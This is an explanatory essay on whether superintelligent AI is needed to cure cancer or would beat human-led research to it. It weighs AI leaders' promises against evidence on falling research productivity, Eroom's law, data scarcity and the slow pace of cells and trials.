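# Superintelligence for curing cancer and other grand challenges, and whether human research would get there first

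## The promise, its terms and the questions inside it

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders often say they are doing so because it could cure cancer. After that, they say, it could perhaps cure most other diseases and ageing, and solve the engineering problems that keep people from living in space. Some critics think human researchers will reach many of these goals anyway with the tools they have now. Others think progress has always been limited by experiments, patients and money rather than by intelligence.

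Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so it matters a great deal who is right. Tristan Harris, who hosts a podcast for the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the AI industry, spells out the implication: if superintelligence can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down is in effect letting people die.

### The promise and the reply

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has put the promise in terms of computing power. "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," he wrote on the blog page headed *Sora update #1*. On the same page he imagines a world "where we cure all diseases", wonders whether people might be starting to colonise space by about 2035, and calls intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress". The other claims rest on that last one, because if a shortage of intelligence limits progress, manufacturing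 more of it should speed progress up.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, reasons in much the same way. He said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that he and his co-founders started DeepMind with the mission of solving intelligence "and then using it to solve everything else". When asked whether AI could end all disease, he called that "within reach", perhaps in about a decade, according to Business Today's *AI could kill all disease in just 10 years* (2025).

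Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made the firmest version of the promise in November 2026, when he told prospective investors that cancer and several other major illnesses would be "relics of the past" in under ten years (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Most of the earlier statements are softer than their critics suggest. Harris introduces his podcast episode with clips of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, then describes the promise as an outright cure, but in the clips Amodei and Altman both use the word "help" and Hassabis adds a "maybe". Amodei himself has called the promise "more a cliche than it is inspiring", according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

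Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, has made the opposing case. The institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarizes her view that biology's complexity, poor data and badly aligned incentives hold cures back more than a lack of intelligence does. She told the Center for Humane Technology that by some estimates medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, while the number of new treatments that regulators approve has stayed flat. The comparison is suggestive, but the quantity of knowledge is a poor measure of insight, because thousands of routine papers would increase it without adding a first-rate idea.

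A limiting factor is the input that sets the pace, so adding more of the others helps little. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on what AI might do for the world, Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains almost nothing by hiring pilots. The marginal returns to intelligence are how much faster or better a task gets done when more or better thinking goes into it and all else stays the same. In his remark about limiters, Altman assumes these returns are high for the great unsolved problems. Javorsky thinks they are low for cancer, at least until people fix the other shortages.

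### Superintelligence, AGI, powerful AI and specialised AI

People in this debate use several names for the AI they have in mind, and the differences affect what they are claiming.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly matches capable humans across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Altman calls it a weakly defined term and uses it for a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, a report on Hassabis, describes it as computers with human-level cognitive abilities. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than AGI.

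Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead, which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Under his definition, it can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies at once, each thinking at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's later essay about risks, repeats the definition unchanged.

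Whether this counts as superintelligence depends on what one measures. A single copy might be only somewhat better than the best human scientist, but millions of them working together at high speed would greatly exceed any human research institute. The group is the relevant measure for questions about the pace of medicine. Harris sets a much higher bar, defining superintelligence as more intelligent and powerful than all of humanity combined. Amodei's predictions and Harris's doubts are therefore partly about different machines.

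Specialised AI is AI for one kind of problem. The best-known example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system behind Hassabis's Nobel Prize, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Javorsky gave other examples to the Center for Humane Technology: programs that find breast cancer in mammograms, predict whether a new compound will be toxic, or help a surgeon judge whether any tumour remains at the edge of a cut.

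Human-led research is research that people direct, with or without today's AI tools. A team that uses AlphaFold to design a drug is still doing human-led research, so the human side of a contest between "humans" and "superintelligence" can use AI too.

### What "curing cancer" could mean

Cancer is more than 200 diseases, as Transformer points out, each involving its own combination of cell types and parts of the body. Amodei notes that doctors have already largely cured some types of leukaemia with CAR-T therapy, in which they take immune cells out of the body and reprogram them to attack the cancer. Other cancers remain about as deadly as they were a decade ago. One discovery probably won't cure them all, and cures are more likely to come at many different times, one for each disease or group of diseases.

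"Cure" is just as unclear. Strictly, it means that the disease does not return after treatment and the patient's risk of death falls back to that of similar people who never had it. Remission means that tests find less cancer or none, but it may come back. Long-term control holds the cancer in check without removing it from the body, much as insulin manages diabetes. Prevention stops people from getting the disease but does not help those who already have it.

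Researchers who study whole populations define cure statistically. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, explains that they may count a cancer as cured if the people who had it are indistinguishable from everyone else after five years. By this measure, better screening might achieve a lot without any new drug. She writes that nearly all patients whose breast cancer has not spread survive for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has reached other parts of the body. But earlier diagnosis also starts the five-year count sooner, so a patient can pass the five-year mark without living any longer than she would have otherwise.

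Speakers have different aims in mind. Fortune (2025) described a billion-dollar US government project for AI supercomputers as a bet on making cancer "more manageable and much more survivable", which means long-term control. Amodei thinks both deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more, which would take a great deal of prevention, and he expects some rare and difficult cancers to persist even then. Demsas finds that people also differ on methods. By her account, Hassabis means tools that speed up drug discovery, while Amodei relies on AI that builds better AI until it can solve everything. Her reading of Amodei goes further than his essay, which deliberately sets aside how powerful AI will come about.

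Curing cancer cannot mean eradicating it, as happened with smallpox. Eradication means permanently reducing an infection to zero cases worldwide, while elimination means doing so within one region or reducing cases below a set threshold. Most cancers arise anew from a person's own cells, so there is no last case after which the world could stop treating them.

### From an idea to a patient

A new drug passes through much the same stages whatever its aim. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein that the disease depends on, and then find or design a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and in animals. Trials in people follow in three phases: phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, phase 2 checks for signs that the treatment works, and phase 3 compares it in a larger group with the existing treatment or a placebo. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration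 in the United States, reviews the results. After approval, manufacturers have to make the drug, health systems have to pay for it and doctors have to get it to patients. AlphaFold is relevant to the early stages. Hassabis told Fortune that knowing a protein's structure is only one small part of the process, and that drugs from Isomorphic, the company he founded to build on AlphaFold, will still have to go through human trials.

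### Necessity, speed and order

People arguing about whether "we need superintelligence to cure cancer" usually treat three questions as one. The first is whether humans could ever cure cancer without it. The second is how much faster research would go once superintelligence exists. The third is whether human research or superintelligence would get there first, counting the years it takes to build superintelligence.

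Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades, Amodei writes, so human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. This implies that AI isn't necessary, but he thinks powerful AI could make progress much faster, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. His claim that humans are on track is a little less secure than it sounds. A fall of 2% a year, kept up for 75 years, would cut the death rate by 78%. That is most of it, but the 95% cut he hopes for with AI would take nearly 150 years at the same pace. Whether humans are "on track" therefore depends on how large a cut counts as success, and on the trend lasting much longer than it has so far.

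Whether human research would get there first depends on facts that the other two questions don't cover. Suppose human-led teams would cure a particular leukaemia in 2040 on their own. A superintelligence that arrives in 2045 is too late for that disease, however capable it is. One that arrives in 2035 could bring the cure forward by at most five years. It might save most of that time if nobody has yet found the right molecule, but hardly any if the molecule is already in a five-year trial. The answer can also differ between cancers, with people curing some first and superintelligence curing others.

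### Who believes what

The boldest position is that superintelligence is needed. Transformer attributes it to the leading developers as a group, saying that they race to build self-improving AI on the assumption that problems as hard as cancer require it. The strict claim is harder to find in their leaders' own words. Hassabis comes close in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika. He says that questions such as the nature of time and gravity have seen little progress in more than fifty years, partly because they are so complex, and that AI is potentially the ultimate tool for them. Slow progress is some evidence of difficulty, but Hassabis does not say there that humans could never succeed alone, and neither does Altman in his remarks about limiters.

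Amodei most clearly defends the view that most of medicine does not need superhuman AI but would advance much faster with it. He extends this view to mental illness, guessing that researchers would be on track to cure or prevent most of it within a century even without AI. He doubts that a superior mind would solve everything in days, because cells, animals and hardware run at their own speed, but he also rejects the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He thinks factors other than intelligence would limit progress heavily at first, and AI would gradually find ways around many of them.

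A third group holds that specialised AI and better institutions are enough, or at least a better bet. Javorsky's *AI vs Cancer* sets out what researchers, policymakers and funders could do now. On the podcast she called for AI tools for particular areas of oncology, support for promising new biology, and repairs to the parts of the medical system that delay progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much of her essay, especially its objection to the belief that technology alone will solve the problem. Hassabis is hard to place, because the 17 drug programmes he described at Isomorphic rely on the kind of specialised AI Javorsky favours.

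Finally, some people expect biology and clinical trials to slow down any AI. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, replied to Amodei that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible, according to Constantin. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drug company Vertex, called such predictions "complete BS" in NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*, saying that none of the roughly 50 AI companies his firm had evaluated had independently produced a working drug. His evidence is about present-day AI, so someone who believes in superintelligence could accept all of it.

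The arguments that Transformer collects are tougher, because they would apply to a mind of any ability. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, points out that nobody can scale up measurements of how long a primate lives. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, observes that making a drug better does not in itself shorten the time needed to prove that it works. If a trial's endpoint (the outcome used to judge the treatment) is survival after five years, researchers have to wait five years for the result. Amodei accepts a version of this. He writes that developing a cancer cure may take a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten, but he thinks that minimum is short enough to allow a transformation within a decade of powerful AI.

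## Why some goals might be too hard for human researchers

For cancer, the full argument that superintelligence is necessary would run like this:

1. Curing most cancers depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.
2. Those discoveries are too hard for human researchers, even with today's tools.
3. A superintelligence could make them.
4. Nothing else could.

Therefore, curing most cancers requires superintelligence.

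Most of the dispute is about premise 2, where "too hard" could mean three things. It could mean that human researchers would never succeed, however long they worked and whatever they spent. Showing this requires a reason why human minds can't find the answer. It could mean that they would succeed, but too late for anyone alive today, and showing this requires only a forecast of the pace of research. Or it could mean that they could succeed in time, but only at a price that no government or company will pay. This depends partly on what people are willing to spend, which they can change.

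Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comes closest to arguing that human research will come too late. He writes that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies, because disease and ageing will kill the people now alive within decades. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view), and on that view a cure that arrives in 2150 is worth almost nothing. But his simplest model assumes that people would have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, so it doesn't show that human medicine will be too slow. He also considers cases in which life expectancy rises without advanced AI.

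### The burden of knowledge

Research might get harder because researchers have more to learn before they can add anything. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) notes that every new researcher is born knowing almost nothing and absorbs information at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for discovery, or learn a narrower field, which makes them more dependent on colleagues. In his example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and Stan Mazor helped to develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

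Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, using a public website to find the ages of about 55,000 inventors. If the burden is growing, inventors should start later, work in larger teams and change fields less often. He found all of these trends:

- The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors.
- The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors who worked alone became about 6% more specialised each decade, judging by how rarely they switched fields between patents.

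Teams were also larger in fields where patents built on more earlier patents. Drug patents had the largest teams of any category, averaging 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

Surprisingly, inventors started at about the same age in nearly every field, however much there was to learn. Jones thinks this is because people avoid careers that require much more training for the same income, so those in fields with more to learn specialize more narrowly instead of training longer.

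The trends fit his theory, but they could have other causes. For example, cheaper communication would also produce larger teams. The inventors whose ages he found were also not a random sample. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* suggests that ideas may face growing barriers to becoming products, or that scientific institutions may be wasting the extra resources they get.

If Jones is right, though, his mechanism is the best reason to think that human minds in particular are part of what makes these goals hard. Each new researcher has to learn immunology from scratch, while an AI that has learned it can be copied.

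### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress each unit of research buys. (This is Charles Jones, a different economist.) They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers,

where the effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth it is supposed to produce has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. In other words, the country has to double its research every 13 years just to keep growing at the same rate.

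For medicine, they used two other measures of progress, the number of new drugs approved and the years of life saved each year as fewer people died of a disease. They compared the years saved with the number of scientific papers about that disease, and then with the number about clinical trials only.

| Area and measure of research | Period | Rise in research | Fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
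| New drugs, by spending | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| All cancers, by papers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| All cancers, by trials | 1975–2006 | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, by papers | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold |
| Breast cancer, by trials | 1975–2006 | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease, by papers | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Heart disease, by trials | 1968–2011 | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

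The change in total progress is less alarming than these falls in productivity. It can be calculated by dividing the rise in research by the fall in productivity. For all cancers together, medicine was adding nearly three times as many years of life annually in 2006 as in 1975. For heart disease, the annual gain was about the same at the end as at the start, and for breast cancer it was more than a quarter smaller.

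The productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

The medical numbers are best treated as rough. The cancer figures rely on five-year survival, so earlier diagnosis may account for some of the rise before 1990. Paper counts are also a crude measure of effort. If scientists now publish more papers for the same amount of work, productivity has fallen less than it seems.

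The OECD describes another objection to the claim that ideas got harder to find. US corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008 while agricultural research stayed roughly constant, so constant effort produced constant gains. Bloom and colleagues count this as a fall in productivity because 1.5 bushels is a shrinking percentage of a growing yield. The objection seems fair for corn, but it doesn't apply to their medical results, which count drugs and years of life rather than percentage growth.

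Other evidence points to a slowdown. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, reports that before the 1970s about 90% of Nobel-winning papers had appeared in the 20 years before the award, while by 2015 closer to 50% had. That could mean fewer great discoveries, or just a longer queue of people waiting for a prize. A slowdown could also have causes other than the difficulty of the problems. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, blame changes in what scientists get rewarded for, which a country could fix without making anyone smarter.

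### Eroom's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2012 Jack Scannell, who studies drug development, and his colleagues named the opposite trend in medicine "Eroom's law", spelling Moore backwards. Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. Over the same period, DNA sequencing, chemical screening and other research tools became enormously cheaper or better.

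Scannell thinks the industry still has plenty of ideas to try, since there are many unused drug targets and a practically infinite number of possible chemical compounds. Part of his explanation is that old successes make new ones harder to sell. When a patent expires, the drug gets much cheaper but works just as well, so any new drug for the same condition has to beat a good, cheap competitor. Over 90% of US prescriptions are now for these generic drugs, up from about a third in 1994. Companies therefore turn to diseases where research has gone badly.

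The other part concerns the animals, cell cultures and computer models that researchers use to decide which drugs to try in people. The most important quality in any of these models is how closely its ranking of drugs matches how well they work in patients. Scannell argues that this usually matters more than being able to test tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates. Good models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure led to good drugs, so companies had little reason to keep using them, while bad models of advanced cancers and Alzheimer's disease stayed in use because they had not led to such drugs. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, and Scannell says nearly everyone involved considered the models used to choose them inadequate.

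The decline stopped around 2010. Approvals had been between 20 and 30 a year and have roughly doubled since, so the claim in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) that they have been flat for decades is out of date. Scannell credits modern genetics, which lets researchers match a disease mechanism to the patients who have it and build better models. This has worked best for rare diseases with simple genetic causes, so each new drug now has fewer eligible patients. The recovery is also small compared with the earlier hundredfold fall.

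Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2023) studied 16 of the largest drug companies from 2001 to 2020 in *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity*. The companies spent about $1.54 trillion on research and launched 251 new drugs, or roughly $6 billion per drug. From the first decade to the second, spending rose by about 40% and yearly output by over 70%, so the cost per drug fell from about $7 billion to under $6 billion. Schuhmacher and colleagues still call productivity a grand challenge, and note that US approvals dropped to 37 in 2022, the lowest since 2016. One bad year isn't much evidence of a new decline, but the old problem may remain despite a decade of modest improvement.

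### More expensive is not the same as impossible

None of these trends shows that human researchers will never cure cancer. Falling productivity means that the next advance takes more effort than the last one, but researchers can still make advances, and in cancer research they continued to do so.

A model that Bloom and colleagues discuss makes the difference clearer. In it,

growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S,

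where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. They estimate β at about 3.4 for the US economy. Suppose the number of researchers never grew again. Starting from growth of 1.5% a year, the level of technology would still double, but this would take nearly 190 years instead of the 46 it would take at a steady 1.5%. Progress never stops in this model. It does become slow enough to be useless to anyone alive today.

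One shouldn't rely too heavily on this, because Bloom and colleagues didn't estimate β for medicine. The model also has no ceiling on technology, so it can't be used to determine whether one exists. But it does show why these trends support "too late" and "too expensive" more than "never".

An impossible problem would presumably show lots of effort and no improvement. Oesophageal cancer looks a bit like this. When Javorsky's father was diagnosed with it, she found a five-year survival rate of 20%, and 14 years later it was 21.9%. But the record would also be flat just before a breakthrough.

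### Whether any problem is closed to human minds

Productivity statistics therefore can't support the claim that human researchers will never reach some goals, so people often compare humans with animals instead. A chimpanzee will not learn calculus however long it studies, and perhaps humans are similarly unable to understand the biology of ageing or cancer.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects this comparison in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, given the right knowledge, and that human minds, unlike those of chimpanzees, can in principle create any possible explanation. Part of his reasoning comes from computer science. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, if it has enough time and memory. If the brain is a computer of this kind, a superior mind could differ from ours only in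 speed and memory, and people can make up for a lack of either with notebooks, machines and colleagues.

If Deutsch is right, no cure that physics permits is permanently out of human reach, so premise 2 is false if it means "never". I would expect a critic to attack the step from being able to follow an explanation to being able to find one. A patient person with a pencil could carry out every instruction in a program that designs drugs, but that wouldn't help her invent the program. Deutsch believes human creativity is universal too, but nobody understands creativity well enough to prove it.

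Deutsch's argument also doesn't account for how long the thinking would take. Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, points out that computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. Kelly is criticising people who expect to reproduce human minds in silicon, but the same point limits Deutsch's argument. If a line of thought would take a machine a day and people ten thousand years, people could complete it in principle, but not soon enough to help patients.

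### Whether more intelligence would help

Kelly is better known for attacking what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations don't remove the problem, because a simulated cell runs faster than a real one only by leaving something out, and researchers still have to check it against real cells in real time.

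Kelly's objection is a good one against a machine that only reads and thinks, but it is weaker against Amodei's powerful AI, which would order materials and direct experiments. Kelly also underrates what thinking can extract from existing data. AlphaFold, for example, learned from measured protein structures to predict unmeasured ones. He accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and denies only that it will do so instantly. Human researchers have to wait for cells too, so thinkism being false only makes superintelligence's advantage over them smaller.

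Javorsky goes further and says the world already has an "oversupply" of brilliant scientists. If a lack of intelligence were holding back cancer research, she argues, these scientists should have produced more cures. For any complex problem, she suggests asking whether a shortage of intelligence is really the obstacle and, if so, whether today's AI could provide what is missing.

Many scientists may be getting disappointing results for several reasons. They may lack good data, good disease models and money, as Javorsky thinks. Or the remaining problems may be so hard that adding people of the same ability achieves little, as someone who wants superintelligence would argue. Bloom's figures fit both explanations. Scannell's account of bad disease models favours Javorsky's, although inventing a better model is partly an intellectual problem. Jones's work suggests a third possibility, that there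 are plenty of brilliant specialists but too few people who understand several specialities. Adding more specialists wouldn't fix that shortage, but a mind that had mastered every field might.

Javorsky's spending figures weaken the claim that human research is "too expensive". She puts the 2025 budget of the National Cancer Institute, which funds most basic cancer research in the United States, at $7.2 billion, or 1.3% of the $540 billion she expects private markets to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. Investors expect profits from AI that have nothing to do with cancer, so they wouldn't simply move that money to cancer research. But it is hard to argue that society can't afford much more cancer research while it spends this much on superintelligence.

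A related reply is that human researchers work together, so superintelligence has to beat the whole research system rather than any one researcher. No one person could develop a modern drug, but companies, universities and governments do it every year. Cleary, Jackson and Ledley traced the research behind the 356 drugs approved in the United States from 2010 to 2019. Work on the drugs' biological targets alone produced about two million publications, and the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research, contributed $187 billion to the research as a whole.

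I think this reply is right about the comparison but doesn't settle the outcome. Institutions are good at problems they can split into pieces, but worse at problems whose solution depends on connecting facts known to people who never meet. They also can't always speed up the work. Among the 232 drugs whose background research Cleary and colleagues modelled, none won approval before research on its target had reached a certain maturity. A superintelligence would still have to bring a field to that point, though it might do so sooner.

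### Enhancing human intelligence

Premise 4 is that only superintelligence could make the missing discoveries. One alternative is to make people smarter. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world make the transition safely. The suggestion is meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, but such people could presumably work on cancer too.

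Using genetics to produce smarter researchers would be slow. Scientists would first need a safe way to change or select the many genes that influence intelligence. The children would then have to grow up and get an education. In Jones's data, which cover only younger first-time inventors, people typically filed their first patent at about 29. On that schedule, a child born in 2035 would start inventing around 2064. Exceptional children might start ten years earlier, but they would still have to learn what earlier researchers had discovered, and there might be only a few of them at first. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but no existing drug or implant turns a healthy adult into a genius.

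Enhancement therefore weakens the claim that only AI could exceed today's researchers, but it would do little for people who are already old or ill. It would help most with problems that are still unsolved in the second half of the century.

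## How superhuman AI would speed up biological discovery, and what would slow it

In a 2024 essay, Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He admits the numbers are a guess, but he explains how he arrived at them, so a critic can check each step.

### The tenfold estimate

The AI Amodei describes would be a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments, much as a professor directs graduate students, and invents new ways to measure things. It could therefore work on getting better data as well as analysing what exists. Many biologists expect little from AI because they think of it only as a way to analyse data, and good analysis can't rescue bad data. Amodei considers this the most common misunderstanding of his view.

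From there, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology.
2. Many more talented, creative researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast.
3. Powerful AI would supply that talent.
4. Most other progress in biology and medicine follows from these discoveries.

Therefore, powerful AI would achieve in five to ten years what people would otherwise need 50 to 100 years to do.

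Most of the discoveries he has in mind are tools that help with many problems. CRISPR, for example, lets scientists edit genes, and better microscopes let them see what is happening inside a cell. A few of the discoveries are ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

Premise 2 is that the marginal returns to intelligence are high for these discoveries, and Amodei gives three reasons for it. The first is that very few researchers make such discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill rather than luck. This is some evidence, but a scientist who succeeds once also gets more money, better equipment and first choice of students, which may explain part of the later success.

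His second reason is that scientists could often have made the discoveries years earlier. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. A smarter researcher might well have seen this sooner, but it is hard to say by how much, because biologists spent part of those 25 years experimenting to find out what CRISPR did in bacteria. Amodei adds that the scientific community delayed other discoveries, including mRNA vaccines, by failing to support them. Those delays are at least as consistent with Javorsky's complaint about institutions as with a shortage of intelligence.

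Finally, Amodei says that successful projects were often small or started as afterthoughts, so ingenuity must have mattered more than money. This is his weakest reason. His own list includes genome sequencing, and *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty's reply to Amodei's essay, describes the 15-year programme that the US government began in 1990 to map the human genome. Looking only at successes also hides the small projects that failed. If thousands of small teams try things and a few get lucky, small teams will account for many of the known successes.

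Together, these reasons make it likely that better researchers would make more major discoveries, but nothing in the essay shows that the increase would be tenfold rather than threefold or thirtyfold.

Premise 4 matters more than it might seem. Suppose the major discoveries drive exactly half of all progress and AI does nothing for the other half. The overall speed-up would then be

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

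Ten years would bring 55 years of progress, and five years about 27. The full tenfold speed-up requires the routine work to speed up as well. Amodei could reply that his virtual biologist would do that work too.

He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, but open to the idea of 1,000 years in five to ten. Although 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate, the longer period leaves room for a delay at the start. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, experiments take time to run, and people have to build the microscopes and laboratories. To get a century of progress in the first year, nearly all of this would have to work the first time. Over ten years, there is time to fail and try again, and a huge number of projects could do this in parallel.

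### Counting researchers

A simpler argument for a large speed-up is based on the number of researchers. The world has perhaps tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers. Once an AI can do their work, the computers that trained it could run hundreds of millions of copies, each much better than the best human. On this argument, people who expect a cure for cancer by 2200 should think there is a good chance of finding one within years of building such an AI.

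The size of the increase depends on which researchers you count. According to McCarty, the United States alone has more than 500,000 life-science researchers. Compared with that workforce, 200 million AI researchers would be a 400-fold increase, not a 10,000-fold one.

Extra researchers also help less and less, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same results. A simple way to express this is

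speed-up = N^λ,

where N is how many times larger the research workforce becomes, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, a thousand times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. If λ is 2/3, they make it 100 times as fast, and if λ is 1/3, only ten times. So Amodei's tenfold estimate is what a thousandfold increase would produce if each doubling of the workforce sped research up by 26%.

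Nobody knows the right λ for medicine, and no field has grown a thousandfold in a few years. Copies of one AI might duplicate each other's work more than people do, since they would share blind spots. Amodei suggests that groups of copies could be trained differently, which might reduce the duplication.

The usual objection to predicting progress from the number of researchers is that something else often holds projects back. Scientists designed the COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, and most of the delay came from testing, manufacturing and distribution. A thousand times as many designers would have saved hardly any time. Defenders of the prediction answer that AI researchers could also work on the slow stages, for example by planning factories and supply lines or training new workers. That would help wherever poor organisation causes the delay, but less where the work has to wait for cells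 to grow.

### Whether Amodei is too cautious

Some critics think Amodei's forecast is far too low because it seems to assume that AI, once smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, will stay at about that level for five to ten years. They see no reason why it would, since AI that can do research could design better AI and better computers, and build the power stations to run them. One critic expects that if AI surpasses top human experts in 2027 and nobody holds it back, energy production could grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035.

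That would take about a million times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so most of the equipment would have to be in space. This forecast is a strange one to rely on when the question is how fast anyone can do things in the physical world. But the criticism doesn't depend on numbers that large, because Amodei's estimate would be incomplete if AI kept improving at all after matching the best scientists.

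Amodei writes in a footnote that powerful AI will probably be used to create even more powerful AI, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit what AI can do. His critics find this overconfident. They argue that AI would put more thought into each of these limits than our whole civilisation has ever put into any subject, so no one can be sure it wouldn't find a way around them.

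How much extra intelligence helps depends on whether it can replace a slow experiment with a fast one. If an experiment requires growing cells for a month, even an AI a thousand times smarter than Amodei's will have to wait a month. But if the AI can devise a different experiment that answers the same question in a day, extra intelligence will remain useful far beyond the human level. Which case is more likely depends on the obstacle.

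### Missing and unusable data

More intelligence doesn't help answer a question when the necessary facts are missing. Amodei makes much the same point as Kelly, using the example of physicists who lack collider data, but adds that superintelligence might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

A lack of data would also slow AI in medicine. Companies could train AI to write and draw because the internet contains billions of examples. There is no comparable record of the molecular changes in human bodies as people age and fall ill, and privacy laws make it hard to create one. Feedback is slow too. A person can judge a picture in seconds, but learning whether a treatment for ageing is safe could take decades.

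The data that does exist is often a mess. Transformer quotes the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who says that his field has "piles and piles of data" but doesn't know how to clean it up, or even whether anyone could. Some of it is in old notebooks and on floppy disks. A superintelligence could presumably read bad handwriting, but it couldn't recover details that nobody recorded, such as the temperature of an incubator.

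The obvious solution is to collect new data, as some organisations already do. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology, told Transformer that he now prefers companies that have found a way to create a dataset where none exists. Cultivarium, a non-profit McCarty describes, collects data on how microbes grow. Its model uses a microbe's genome to predict whether the microbe tolerates oxygen, with 92% accuracy, and its best temperature, with 73% accuracy.

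But microbes are cheap and grow quickly. Martin Borch Jensen, chief scientific officer of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will get stuck on questions that need data "that we can't scale". How cancer spreads is probably one of these questions. Before any cell leaves a breast tumour, the tumour releases proteins into the blood that prepare other organs to receive its cells. Researchers can't see this in a dish of tumour cells, so they have to study living animals.

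More data might not remove all of the uncertainty either. McCarty reports that when scientists deleted a gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the other 60% seemed entirely normal. Cells have backup systems, which evidently worked in some mice but not in others. A superintelligence might find out why, but if the difference was caused by chance events early in development, no amount of intelligence could predict which mice would live.

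### The speed of cells and animals

E. coli, the bacterium that biologists study most, divides about every 20 minutes, according to McCarty, while human cells divide about once a day. Growing a million cells from one takes about 20 rounds of division, or about seven hours for the bacterium and nearly three weeks for human cells. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which is part of nearly every experiment in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Animal experiments can take months.

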